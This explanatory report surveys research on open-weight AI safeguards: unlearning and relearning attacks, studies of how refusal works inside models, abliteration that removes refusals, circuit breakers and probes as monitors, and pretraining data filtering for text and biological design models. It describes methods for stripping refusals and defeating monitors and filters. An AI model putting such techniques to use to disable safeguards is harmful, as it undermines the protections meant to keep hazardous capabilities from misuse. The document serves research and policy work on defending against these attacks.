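Retesting has also shown that when a model regains little knowledge after an attack, that is a good sign only if the unlearning method had removed the knowledge to begin with. *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026) compares many unlearned versions of four open models, including Llama-3.1-8B, Llama-3.2-3B and Zephyr-7B. The methods that looked best before an attack tended to show the most recovery after it. The largest recovery was for RMU on Zephyr, where accuracy rose 28 percentage points from near chance.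 Some other methods showed almost no recovery, but only because they had barely changed the model.

Newer methods resist some relearning. *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* (2026) adds a form of protective training called BECON to NPO, a common unlearning method, and tests the combination on Zephyr-7B. After retraining on 60 examples, the model with NPO alone answered 63% of the biology questions correctly, about as many as the original Zephyr. With BECON added, it answered 36%. However, this attack was light compared with the 500-step attacks that Tamirisa and colleagues used, and a determined person would keep retraining the model.

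Loss of general ability remains a problem for some methods. *SAUL* (2026) compares several on Zephyr-7B, after adjusting each one until the model's WMDP score was close to chance. Most left the MMLU score at about 54%, as did *SAUL*'s own method. One designed to resist relearning left it at 41%, a loss comparable to TAR's two years earlier.

Other researchers are changing what they try to remove, or where the model stores it. Yang, Yu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Distinguishable Deletion* that most methods suppress particular answers and leave the underlying knowledge largely intact. They train the model to be unsure about the whole range of possible answers on a forbidden subject, and use a measure of that uncertainty to trigger a refusal. They report average gains over earlier methods of 25% on Llama and 33% on Qwen across three benchmarks, including WMDP. Someone running the model privately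 could presumably leave out the refusal step, so protection after release would depend on the deletion.

*Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (2026) takes a different approach with mixture-of-experts models, which contain many smaller networks called experts and use only some of them for each token. The method moves hazardous knowledge into a few experts, deletes them, and then applies RMU lightly to clean up what is left. It removed about as much hazardous knowledge as the strongest ordinary unlearning methods. As in earlier work, the side effects were concentrated in related subjects. When the target was biology, ten biology and health subjects accounted for 57–75% of the fall in the MMLU score, although they make up only 15% of the questions. The tests included Google's Gemma 4. The method requires rearranging and deleting parts of the network, which no API permits.

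This work hasn't shown which post-training method is best, because each paper uses its own attacks and comparisons. The several hundred steps reported by Casper and colleagues is still the most useful estimate of how well such methods hold up against independent testers. Pretraining data filtering is the most tamper-resistant safeguard so far, according to *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026).

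Casper and colleagues suggested that tamper-resistance training might work better during pretraining than after it. Glarou and Jaggi (2026) tried something similar in *DETER*. They removed medical text from the training data and periodically trained the model during pretraining to predict such text badly. To bring a one-billion-parameter model trained this way up to the level of an unfiltered one, an attacker needed more than 20 times as much medical text as with filtering alone. The result is a promising start, since they used medicine as a harmless test subject and the model was small by current standards. The method cannot be applied to a released model that has already finished pretraining.

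Most work on finished models still uses old ones. *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (November 2026) tests its method on Phi-1.5B, Zephyr-7B, Llama-3-8B and Yi-34B, and compares it only with RMU on the two larger models. Zephyr dates from 2023 and is far weaker than current open models, but using it allows a direct comparison with earlier methods.

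## What have open models shown about how refusal works?

To learn how refusal works, researchers study a model's activations, the internal numbers that RMU also alters. They record the activations for requests the model refuses and requests it answers, compare the two sets, and then alter some activations to see whether the model behaves differently.

Like other interpretability research, research on refusal needs access to a model's internals. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, reviewed more than 250 publications that needed a model's weights and more than 130 that used closed models. In the closed-model studies, researchers did almost nothing except send prompts. Some APIs expose a little of a model's internals, but CSET judged this too limited for detailed study.

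### One direction in thirteen models

A single token usually has thousands of activations, which can be treated as the coordinates of a point, like latitude and longitude on a map. Moving the point in a particular direction changes many coordinates together in set proportions, just as travelling north-east changes both latitude and longitude. Earlier researchers had found directions that correspond to concepts such as truth, humour and the language of a text.

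In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) studied 13 open chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters, from the Qwen, Yi, Gemma, Llama 2 and Llama 3 families. In each model they found a single direction in its internal activations that largely controlled whether it refused. When they strengthened the signal along this direction, the models refused harmless requests. One Gemma model, asked for the physical benefits of yoga, replied that yoga could be dangerous. When they suppressed the signal, the models stopped refusing most of a set of 100 harmful requests.

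Suppressing the refusal signal did little other damage. For the largest model in each family, the score on MMLU, a general knowledge test, changed by at most 1.4 points. Scores on a test of truthfulness fell by 1.0 to 3.5 points, perhaps because some of its questions concern conspiracy theories and stereotypes, which are close to subjects that models refuse to discuss. Refusal training had apparently added a narrow signal that the models' other abilities did not depend on.

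The same direction helped explain why adding certain strings of near-gibberish to a harmful request can prevent a refusal. In the smallest Qwen model, one such string weakened the refusal signal until the activations resembled those for a harmless request. Arditi and colleagues tested only one string on one model, so this evidence is thin. They also warned that their findings might not hold for larger or proprietary models, and that the direction might represent something like "harm" or "danger" instead of refusal itself.

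### The first few words of a reply

Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, found a different kind of shallowness. They compared the chat versions of Llama-2-7B and Gemma-7B with the base models from which Meta and Google had made them. A language model writes by assigning a probability to every possible next token, so the researchers could measure how much safety training had changed those probabilities at each point in a harmful answer. For position *k* they calculated

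D(*k*) = sum over all tokens *w* of p_chat(*w*) × log[p_chat(*w*) / p_base(*w*)]

where both probabilities depend on the request and on the first *k* − 1 tokens of the answer. The result, called the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero when the two models make identical predictions. It was high for the first few tokens and much lower afterwards. Training had mostly taught the models to open with a refusal, and on a set of 330 harmful requests Llama's chat model began with "I cannot" or "I apologize" 96.1% of the time.

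Those opening words alone produce much of a model's refusal behavior. The Llama base model, which has no safety training, gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the requests. Making its replies begin with "I apologize, but I cannot" reduced the figure to 2.1%. Conversely, once a chat model's reply was a few tokens into a harmful answer, the chance of a harmful response rose from near zero to over 50%.

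Qi and colleagues trace the problem to how developers train models. People who write example replies don't naturally write one that starts to help with a crime and then stops. In later training, a model that always opens with a refusal never produces a half-finished harmful answer, so it isn't penalized for how it would continue one. This also helps explain the cheap fine-tuning results of 2023. Six steps of training on harmful examples raised the Llama chat model's rate of harmful answers from 1.5% to 87.9%, and the largest changes were in the first few tokens.

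The researchers then trained the model on replies that start out harmful and then turn to a refusal, which made it more resistant to several common attacks. Others have continued this work. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) changed the order of the training examples and reduced the probability of harmful text about three times as much as standard training did, and the effect lasted well into the reply. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) found that harmful content is still clearly detectable in a model's activations deep into an answer, and that a safeguard can use this signal to stop the harmful output.

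### Revisions to the single direction

Later studies found that more than one direction controls refusal. Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, used a more powerful method to search Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 models. They found several directions that control refusal independently of one another, and ranges of directions between them that also control it.

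In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) compared 11 kinds of refusal, including refusals of dangerous requests, of questions too vague to answer and of tasks the model can't do. Each kind had its own direction, but strengthening any of them had nearly the same effect: the model refused more requests of every kind, including harmless ones. The choice of direction mainly affected the wording of the refusal. This explains how Arditi and colleagues could control refusal with one direction even though the model's internal structure is more complicated. Suppressing the safety direction left some refusals in place, mostly ones unrelated to safety.

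*LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) identified one direction in models' activations for whether a request is harmful and another for whether to refuse it. Moving activations along the harmfulness direction made models treat harmless instructions as harmful, while moving them along the refusal direction produced refusals without changing their assessment of harm. A prompt that gets past a model's refusals may therefore leave the harm signal in place, where a monitor could detect it. *HARC* (2026) found the same separation in five model families and proposes a defence that ties the two directions together.

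In reasoning models, the chain of thought that the model writes before it answers can also affect refusal. In *Beyond a Single Direction*, Yang, Meier and colleagues (2026) studied an 8-billion-parameter Llama model that DeepSeek had trained to imitate its R1 model. They interfered with the model's refusal direction on 100 harmful requests that it normally refused. This reversed only 39% of the refusals when the original reasoning was kept in place, but 94% when the model wrote new reasoning under the same interference. The written reasoning evidently supports the refusal, so an attacker or a defender has to consider it as well as the refusal direction. The researchers could not repeat the experiment on proprietary models, whose developers don't show the reasoning in unaltered form.

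Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (2025), in *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?*, tested four open reasoning models, including OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b. Suppressing a refusal direction worked less reliably than in ordinary chat models and typically lowered scores on harmless reasoning tests by 5–30%. In the imitation model that Yang and colleagues used, the first sentence of the reasoning often determined whether the model would refuse a borderline request, while in gpt-oss the decision developed gradually. The researchers suspect that a model trained to imitate another's reasoning may learn the form of that reasoning without its full function. If so, safety findings from such models, which are popular because they are small and free, may not apply to models trained in other ways. The two models also differ in size, so the cause remains uncertain.

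Most of these studies used general collections of harmful requests that included little biology. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026) applies the method to the WMDP questions, using Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B. It reports that requiring a model to answer with a letter, as multiple-choice tests do, suppresses refusal. A WMDP score therefore measures knowledge but is a poor guide to whether the model would refuse the same question in conversation.

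### Defences that work on activations

Circuit breaking, which Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*, tries to interrupt a harmful answer while the model is producing it. The method is a relative of RMU. RMU pushes the activations for hazardous text towards a random vector, while circuit breaking pushes them away from their original direction. With new(*t*) and old(*t*) again standing for the activations of the altered and the original model, training minimises two quantities:

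rerouting loss = max(0, cosine similarity of new(*t*) and old(*t*)) on harmful text

retain loss = ‖new(*t*) − old(*t*)‖ on harmless text

Cosine similarity is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. At 0, the later layers no longer receive the signal they need to continue the harmful answer, whichever prompt led to it. The average success rate across a range of attacks fell from 76.7% to 9.8% on a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model and from 38.1% to 3.8% on Llama-3-8B, while scores for general ability hardly changed.

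These figures made the models look safer against the strongest attackers than they were. A month later, Schwinn (2024), in *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers*, improved one of the attacks Zou and colleagues had used and reported a 100% success rate against the protected models. That attack requires access to the model's internals, so it matters most for open weights. The result does not show that someone limited to ordinary prompts could do as well.

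Latent adversarial training teaches a model to refuse harmful requests even when its activations have been altered. Each training step finds a small change to the activations that makes a harmful answer as likely as possible, then adjusts the weights so that the model answers safely despite the change. In *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024) combined this with refusal training and a related defence. On Llama-3-8B, the average success rate of five kinds of attack fell from about 22% to 2%, while the MMLU score fell from 63.8% to 61.3%. On Llama 2, the combination matched or beat an earlier defence on nearly every measure, using less than one seven-hundredth of the computation. Adding latent adversarial training to the unlearning method RMU also made the unlearned knowledge harder to restore.

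### Probes

A probe is a small classifier that reads a model's activations and outputs a score, such as how likely a request is to be harmful. The simplest probes just multiply each activation by a learned number and add up the results. Because the model already computes the activations, running a probe adds almost no computation.

In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025), McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues trained probes on Llama-3.3-70B to recognise conversations that could lead to serious harm, a category that includes medical questions as well as misuse. The probes performed about as well as medium-sized language models that read the conversation as text, while using roughly a millionth of the compute. But when the researchers allowed only 1% of harmless conversations to trigger an alarm, the best probe caught 43% of the high-stakes ones, compared with 55% for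 the best language model. They recommend probes as a first filter that passes doubtful cases to a monitor that uses more compute. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) describes probes that Google has since developed for its closed Gemini models.

Probes lose accuracy on unfamiliar material. In *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026), every probe for high-stakes conversations scored 0.20–0.28 lower on a new dataset, on a scale where 1 is perfect. In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026), probes trained on a base model still worked on chat and reasoning models derived from it, in four model families, but they flagged 29–42% of harmless prompts that sounded harmful.

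False alarms of this kind are a particular problem in biology, where a vaccine researcher and an attacker may ask about the same pathogen in similar words. *The Entanglement Wall* (2026) tested probes on pairs of harmful and legitimate requests about the same topic and concluded that probes can detect risk but should not be relied on to judge context.

### Did publication help attackers more than defenders?

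An obvious objection to this research is that it made refusals easier to remove. Arditi and colleagues published their code and reported altering a 70-billion-parameter model for less than $5. Their method was no cheaper than fine-tuning was by then, but it was simpler and didn't require collecting harmful answers. The technique became known as abliteration, and *Abliteration Mitigation via Refusal Aliases* (Truong, 2026) calls it a prominent safety concern.

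Models without refusals are now easy to find. *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) counted 12,360 Hugging Face repositories connected with removing safeguards. Of these, 3,471 held the altered models themselves, and most of the rest held compressed copies. These totals cover every method of removal, so they can't show how much the refusal-direction paper contributed. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (2025), a study of uncensored models in cybercrime, dates the growth in their numbers from April 2023, more than a year before that paper appeared.

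Arditi and colleagues anticipated this objection. They conceded that their method "marginally lowers the bar" for altering open models, but argued that people already knew fine-tuning could do the same, and that policymakers needed evidence of how fragile refusals are. Within three months, Yu, Hambardzumyan and colleagues (2024) had used the result to build a defence, described in *Robust LLM safeguarding via refusal feature adversarial training*, that simulates the loss of the refusal signal during training. It made three models more resistant to a wide range of attacks and required much less computation than earlier adversarial training.

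That defence addresses hostile prompts, which closed models face too. Refusals have proved harder to protect when a model's weights are public. *An Embarrassingly Simple Defense Against LLM Abliteration Attacks* (2025) trained small Llama and Qwen models to give longer, reasoned refusals, and the models still refused more than 90% of harmful requests after abliteration. Truong's method improved the refusal score after an attack by 14.7 points on Gemma-2-9B but by only 2.2 on Llama-3-8B. *Decoy Direction Optimization* (2026) misleads the attacker with a false signal and matches more resource-intensive defences across six model families. The paper also reports that an attacker who keeps adapting remains a problem for every defence it evaluated.

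The exchange has therefore favoured defenders of closed models, who can combine the new training methods and probes with monitoring. For open models, attackers gained a simpler tool, and defenders still have no lasting defence against it. The added harm is probably modest because fine-tuning could already remove refusals, but for the same reason the paper's warning to policymakers largely repeated the 2023 studies. The paper's distinctive contribution was to explain the weakness well enough for others to design defences against it, which required models whose activations the researchers could read and change.

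## Can pretraining data filtering be studied without a fully open training stack?

Research on unlearning and refusal starts from a finished model, which anyone can download if the weights are open. To test a pretraining filter, researchers have to train their own models, with the filter and without it. They need the training documents, the code to train a model on them, and enough computing power to do it several times.

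AI companies can study pretraining data filtering privately with their own training stacks, but outsiders depend on a fully open one. The most thorough public experiment so far is *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025), by a team from EleutherAI, the University of Oxford and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models. *Deep Ignorance* examined whether a model that had never read about hazardous biology would be harder to misuse after release than one trained to forget it.

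### How the filter worked

The WMDP benchmark came with 24,453 scientific papers on subjects close to biological weapons. O'Brien and colleagues used these papers as examples of what to remove. They had Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight model, pick out scientific terms that rarely appear in ordinary text, and kept 6,178 terms after further checks. The first stage of the filter flags any document that contains at least two of these terms. This plain text search needs no AI chips, and it let about 92% of the pretraining documents through.

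The keyword stage caught 98% of the target documents in a labelled test set, but only 44% of the documents it flagged were targets. The second stage is a classifier, a small language model that the team trained to distinguish hazardous subjects from general biology. It checks each flagged document and restores those it classifies as harmless.

The team compared several combinations. Their "strong" filter is the simpler one. It uses only the keyword stage and discards everything flagged, which removed 8.42% of the pretraining documents. The "weak" filter does the same for pretraining, but adds the classifier when filtering the data for annealing, a shorter final stage of training on higher-quality text. The weak filter removed 4.96% of the annealing documents, and the strong filter removed 9.36%.

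All the models had 6.9 billion parameters and the same architecture as one of EleutherAI's Pythia models. Each was trained on 550 billion tokens, of which 500 billion came from a public collection of web pages. The rest included many scientific papers, so that the unfiltered model would learn enough biology for the effect of filtering to show. The team replaced any text a filter removed with the same amount of other text. Because the models differed only in their data, the team could attribute any gap in biology scores to the filter.

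The team estimated the computing needed for one model as

8.32 × 6.86 billion parameters × 550 billion tokens ≈ 3.14 × 10²² operations

The usual multiplier is 6, but this training set-up repeated some calculations to save memory. Building the filter and running both of its stages on all the data took 2.62 × 10²⁰ operations, or 0.83% as many as training. Filtering therefore adds little computation, but testing a filter requires training models, each of which took about five days on 128 Nvidia H100 chips. The computing contract for all the pretraining came to $476,000.

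### What the filtered models knew

A model can score 46% on WMDP's biology questions by always choosing the longest answer. The team therefore dropped 405 questions that three other models had answered correctly from the options alone. They also used a completion test, which hides the options and checks which of the four answers the model assigns the highest probability. The table gives the percentage of correct answers. Random guessing would score 25% on both biology tests.

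| Test | No filter | Strong filter | Weak filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology, multiple choice | 43.0 | 35.4 | 34.0 |
| Biology, completion | 36.3 | 24.4 | 26.8 |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 44.9 | 43.2 | 44.8 |
| Average of four general tests | 56.1 | 55.5 | 57.9 |

The filtered models scored at about chance on the completion test. On multiple choice, they kept at least half of the unfiltered model's margin above chance, and circuit breaking, the post-training defence described earlier, lowered scores further. General ability hardly changed. Judged only on the models as released, filtering was about as effective as existing methods but took much more work.

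Filtering's advantage appeared when the team tampered with the models by training each one further on the WMDP biology papers, for up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens. The filtered models' biology scores rose but stayed below the unfiltered model's. Circuit breaking on its own failed quickly. It also failed when the extra training used only Wikipedia articles, so someone adapting the model for an innocent purpose could have undone the safeguard by accident. Training on the same articles didn't change the filtered models' biology scores. Independent testers had broken earlier defences within several hundred steps, so filtering withstood more than ten times as many. However, O'Brien and colleagues ran the attacks themselves and warned that other attacks might work better.

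Filtering pretraining data can't stop a user from supplying the missing knowledge in the prompt. The team made 1,000 questions from the abstracts of WMDP's biology papers. The filtered models scored close to chance without the abstract, but nearly as well as the unfiltered model when the prompt included it. Adding circuit breaking to a filtered model prevented much of this improvement, but no combination of defences withstood further training combined with supplied text.

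Besides filtering the data, the team tried to teach the model falsehoods. They had Claude 3.7 Sonnet rewrite the papers with errors and mixed the results into the annealing data. This gave no clear benefit over filtering alone, and training on the false papers often raised the filtered models' biology scores. The team suspects that even wrong biology made the models familiar enough with the subject to guess better. Like the main result, this one would have been hard to get from downloaded weights, because it depends on the model's pretraining data.

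### What it costs to undo

The 10,000-step attack took about 17 hours on two Nvidia H200 chips, and later estimates put its cost at about $50 to $200. The filtered models partly withstood the attack, so fully reversing the filter would cost more than these estimates, which critics have treated as the price of doing so. Even so, O'Brien and colleagues conceded that anyone able to run 100 steps can almost certainly run many more, and that a few thousand extra steps cost very little.

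They have more hope that the scarcity of hazardous data will hold attackers back. WMDP, a fairly harmless stand-in for such data, cost more than $200,000 to make. Someone assembling hazardous text might need tens of thousands of dollars and the help of experts. But this is a guess, because nobody has measured how much text an attacker would need or how good it would have to be.

A later paper, *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (Rosati, Carbo and colleagues, 2026), questions whether filtering makes a model resistant to tampering. The study used the filtered and unfiltered models that the Deep Ignorance team had released. It found that an attacker could remove most of the filtered model's apparent disadvantage with an extra measure that took almost no additional effort. After a short period of training, the filtered model answered 54% of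 new biology questions correctly with this measure and 45% without it, compared with 60% for the unfiltered model. Rosati and colleagues ran each version three times, for 293 steps, and they limit the conclusion to those conditions. They also constructed a mathematical example of a model that holds no information about a subject and still learns it in a single step. A developer therefore can't prove that a model will be slow to learn a subject just by showing that its training data left the subject out.

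These results look weaker than the institutions first suggested. In August 2025, the University of Oxford's *Study finds filtered data stops openly-available AI models from performing dangerous tasks* called the work a major advance and quoted Casper as saying the model "had no basis for acquiring dangerous capabilities, even after further training attempts". The paper's tests don't support a claim that strong, since further training did raise the scores. EleutherAI was more careful and said it hoped only that filtering would be enough against people who lack data.

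By autumn 2026, O'Brien thought his own 2025 paper had been too optimistic. He still believed that filtering keeps a model from learning a subject, but he no longer thought it sufficient for open weights, because an attacker can train the model on the missing material or put it in the prompt. The paper had played down the risk from prompting because a person with a search tool could read the same documents without the model. O'Brien now saw this as a failure to look beyond the chatbots of the time. He pointed out that he knows how to program and still gets a great deal of help from AI agents that run his experiments. By the same reasoning, a capable agent could help an attacker far more than the documents alone. He wanted developers to invest in models that resist reasoning about a hazardous subject as well as learning it, and thought they had barely started.

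Agents may also reduce the skill needed for tampering. *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape*, from the AI policy research organisation GovAI, warns that language models can help people remove safeguards from open biological models, and that those safeguards often consist of data filtering.

Filtering still has the best evidence of any safeguard for open weights, at least against people with little data, money or persistence. It would probably only briefly delay a group with a few thousand dollars and suitable documents.

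### Why OpenAI's filter seemed to do so little

OpenAI also filtered the data for gpt-oss and found no clear effect. It reused a filter it had built for GPT-4o to remove hazardous text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear subjects, and roughly halved the text it took from several biology datasets. Wallace and colleagues then compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, a closed OpenAI model that scored similarly on general tests but had no such reduction in its biology data. After they trained both models not to refuse, o4-mini did no better in biology, though they had expected it to.

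Casper and colleagues describe the filter as ineffective. Wallace and colleagues say more mildly that filtering "did not lead to easy wins". They add that an attacker might also gain little by training gpt-oss on the text it had missed.

Several explanations could reconcile this result with *Deep Ignorance*. A fact that appears in many papers will probably remain after half of a dataset is removed. OpenAI's tests included skills such as finding errors in laboratory protocols, which may depend more on general reasoning than WMDP does. The model may also have learned biology during its extensive post-training. Because gpt-oss and o4-mini are different models, comparing them can't isolate the effect of the data the way comparing O'Brien's matched models can. If o4-mini's data had also gone through the older GPT-4o filter, the comparison would provide no evidence about that filter's effect.

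Nobody outside OpenAI can tell which of these explanations is right. To find out, researchers would need a record of which documents the company removed, how much text they contained and what stayed in, or better still an unfiltered version of gpt-oss. Having the weights doesn't help much, because researchers can measure how well gpt-oss performs on virology questions but not how well it would have performed without the filter.

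OpenAI is not unusual in this. O'Brien and colleagues found that several leading developers mentioned filtering for harmful content, but none said precisely what they had removed or how they had judged the result. EleutherAI's *Deep Ignorance*, an article about the same project, gives two reasons for the secrecy, neither related to biosecurity: companies don't want to help their competitors, and a detailed account of training data could expose them to copyright lawsuits.

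Casper and colleagues conclude that filtering can produce lasting gaps when it removes a whole field of science or engineering, and they count an experiment at Anthropic among the successes. Filtering has worked less well for narrow scientific topics and for general behaviour such as toxic language or compliance with harmful requests. O'Brien and colleagues examined models that another team had trained on data filtered for harmful content, and found that they did not consistently resist tampering better than unfiltered ones. Their explanation is that a model needs particular documents to learn precise facts, but can pick up rudeness or compliance almost anywhere. This is plausible, but it doesn't explain gpt-oss, whose filter targeted knowledge.

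In a more recent case, Moonshot said that it filtered training data to curb the hacking ability of its open-weight model Kimi K3.1 Pro. O'Brien thought the results on the company's private tests looked weak. Without the details, it is again hard to say whether the filter was too narrow or the approach doesn't work for hacking.

### Who pays for open training stacks

*Deep Ignorance* was possible because others had already published most of what it needed. EleutherAI had released the training software and the Pythia design. The web pages came from DataComp for Language Models (DCLM), a project that publishes a huge web collection for comparing ways to select training data. The company Zyphra had removed the duplicates. CoreWeave, which rents out AI chips, donated computing for work on the filters, and the team ran its tampering tests on Isambard, a British research supercomputer.

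Pythia, DCLM and three similar projects differ in what they provide and in who supports them.

| Project | What it provides | Main support | Latest position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia (EleutherAI) | Models up to 12 billion parameters, with many checkpoints | Computing from Stability AI | Finished in 2023, still in use |
| DCLM (universities and companies) | Web text and a standard way to test data choices | Participants, including Apple and Toyota Research Institute | Released in 2024, used by later projects |
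| OLMo (Allen Institute for AI) | Models, data, code and checkpoints | Philanthropy; $152 million from Nvidia and the US National Science Foundation | Olmo 3 released in November 2025 |
| Common Pile (EleutherAI and partners) | Eight terabytes of public-domain and openly licensed text | Non-profits, universities and companies | First version released in June 2025 |
| Marin (led from Stanford) | Models, with experiments public from the planning stage | Computing from Google | Models of 8 and 32 billion parameters released in 2025 |

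Little of this money is meant for biosecurity. The sponsors mostly want cheaper scientific tools, better open models or customers for their chips, and safeguard researchers benefit as a side effect. If a sponsor changed its plans, the work could stop even if no government restricted it.

Open training data is also vulnerable to copyright claims. Pythia was trained on the Pile, which included a large set of pirated books that the hosting site took down in 2023 after a complaint. The Common Pile was made partly to avoid this problem and contains only text that its makers believe they may share, but it is much smaller than DCLM. A court ruling against publishing web text could therefore damage filtering research more than a ban on publishing weights would.

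Older stacks remain useful for small experiments. Rosati and colleagues used a Pythia model with 160 million parameters to study how the order of training data affects later learning. University groups have also trained their own models. Glarou and Jaggi, at the Swiss university EPFL, used models of up to a billion parameters in their work on a method that suppresses a subject during pretraining. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* applies filtering to protein models of up to three billion parameters.

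Computing power is the main limit on larger experiments. In 2026, O'Brien said that EleutherAI and Geodesic Research, another research group, wanted to measure how the effect of filtering changes with model size but lacked the computing power. They would need to train filtered and unfiltered models at several sizes. A company with a frontier system could easily pay for this, but has little reason to publish the details.

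### Would a rule on frontier weights reach this work?

A ban on releasing the weights of frontier systems would leave nearly all of this research unaffected. Laws often identify such systems by the amount of computation used to train them. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses systemic risk, and California's law on frontier AI sets its threshold at 10²⁶. Each *Deep Ignorance* model used about 1/300 of the European threshold and 1/3,000 of the Californian one. Even the largest Olmo 3 model, with 32 billion parameters, used around 10²⁴ operations.

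A rule based on biology scores instead could hinder the experiment more, because the experiment needs an unfiltered model that knows biology. But the threshold would have to be very low to affect it, because the unfiltered *Deep Ignorance* model answered 53% of all WMDP biology questions correctly, fewer than Zephyr-7B, a model from 2023.

The research also depended indirectly on open weights, because the team used Llama 3.3 70B to find its keywords and to label about 75,000 web documents for the classifier. A ban on new open-weight releases wouldn't remove a model that people have already downloaded, and a closed model could do the same job if its provider permitted so many requests about pathogens.

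A ban would conflict with the larger experiment that O'Brien and colleagues call for, on bigger and more capable models. If someone paid for a matched pair of filtered and unfiltered models near the frontier, the team could train both and publish the scores, but it couldn't release the unfiltered model, and perhaps not the filtered one either. Outsiders then couldn't test the result as Rosati and colleagues tested the 2025 models, because that required both sets of weights.

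## Does safeguard research on biological design models need released weights?

Data filtering is also the usual safeguard for biological foundation models, which learn from protein or genome sequences instead of text. Scientists use these models to predict how a protein folds or what a mutation will do, and to design new proteins and DNA sequences. The same abilities might help someone design a more dangerous virus, so some developers leave viral sequences out of the training data. Outside researchers first tested this safeguard on a filtered model whose weights were public. A later team trained its own models with and without the filter and got much clearer answers.

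### Protein and genome models

A protein is a chain of amino acids, which biologists write as a string of letters, using a different letter for each of the 20 standard types. ESM-2, Meta's family of protein models, learned by filling in hidden letters. ESM3, a later model from the company EvolutionaryScale, can also generate new proteins. Evo 2 works on DNA and predicts the next letter of a genome, much as a chat model predicts the next word. The Arc Institute, a Californian research organisation, built Evo 2 with Stanford University, Nvidia and others. The larger of the model's two main versions has 40 billion parameters and learned from 9.3 trillion letters of DNA.

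Developers usually release biological design models openly. Most are far smaller than frontier systems, so academic laboratories can run and adapt them. For example, *From single-sequences to evolutionary trajectories* (2026) used ESM-2 to study how the virus that causes COVID-19 might evolve. In *Genome modeling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2* (2025), Brixi, Durrant and colleagues explain that they released the weights, code and training data so that others could examine, reproduce and extend the work. The research organisation Biohub released the newest ESM models openly in June 2026, according to Rosetta Commons' *Biohub releases open source models that utilize evolution to design disease target binders* (2026).

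Few biological design models have any safeguards. Epoch AI's *Announcing expanded biology AI coverage* reports that under 3% of the models in its dataset have them, although the most capable models tend to have more safeguards.

### What ESM3-open and Evo 2 left out

Refusal training is of little use for a genome model such as Evo 2, because users prompt it with DNA and state no purpose that it could be trained to refuse. Filtering the training data is simpler than it is for text. Public databases record which organism each sequence came from, so a developer can remove whole groups of viruses without the keyword lists and classifiers that O'Brien and colleagues needed.

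The Evo 2 team left out the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group that includes animals, plants and fungi, but kept bacteriophages, which infect bacteria. For ESM3-open, the public version of ESM3, the developers removed sequences unique to viruses and any sequences from the US government's list of dangerous agents and toxins. They also removed the model's ability to follow prompts about viruses and toxins.

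Both teams checked the effect. ESM3-open became much worse at predicting what mutations do to viral proteins, but hardly worse on other proteins. Evo 2's predictions for proteins from human viruses did not correlate with laboratory measurements, and its output when generating such proteins was effectively random. But Brixi and colleagues warned that further training for a specific task "may circumvent this risk mitigation measure".

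### Testing Evo 2 from its released weights

In *Open-weight genome language model safeguards*, Black, Hanke and colleagues (2025) tested that warning on the 7-billion-parameter version of Evo 2. They trained one copy further on 110 genomes of viruses that infect humans and another, as a control, on bacteriophage genomes. They redacted parts of their method and did not publish the code.

One test measured perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts the next letter. DNA has four letters, so random guessing gives 4 and perfect prediction gives 1. On 12 human viruses that none of the models had seen, the median was 3.83 for the released model, 3.73 for the control and 3.55 for the copy trained on human viruses. The difference between the control and the copy trained on human viruses was not statistically significant. The other test was identifying mutations that help the COVID-19 virus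 escape antibodies. The copy trained on human viruses scored 0.59, where 0.5 is chance, while a specialised tool scored 0.8.

In the version of the paper published in November 2025, further training restored a little of what the filter was meant to prevent. The experiment could not show how much of the filter's effect this undid, because nobody had an unfiltered Evo 2 to compare with. The training reversed nearly all of the effect if an unfiltered model would have reached a perplexity of 3.5 on the same viruses, but very little of it if that model would have reached 2.5. The researchers also had to shorten the model's input from a million letters to about 4,000, which may have damaged the model and makes the figures harder to interpret.

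Wei, Che and colleagues (2025), in *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models*, also had no unfiltered Evo 2 for comparison. They instead used ESM-2, whose developers had not filtered out viruses. After further training of Evo 2, equivalent to about 29 hours on one H100 chip, the correlation between its predictions and laboratory measurements of viral mutations rose from 0.034 to 0.164, close to ESM-2's level. But ESM-2 has a different design and was trained on proteins, so its score does not reliably indicate how well an unfiltered Evo 2 would have done.

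The team also trained a probe on the activations of the released Evo 2, without changing the model's weights. The probe predicted the effects of mutations about as well as ESM-2 did. The filter may therefore have left useful knowledge in place, but finding out whether it lowered the probe's score at all would require a comparison with an unfiltered Evo 2. Wei and colleagues considered the model's abilities too limited to pose a real-world threat.

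### Filtered models and their unfiltered twins

In October 2026, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues published the missing comparison for protein models, *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*. They worked at the UK AI Security Institute, the University of Oxford, SecureBio and other organisations.

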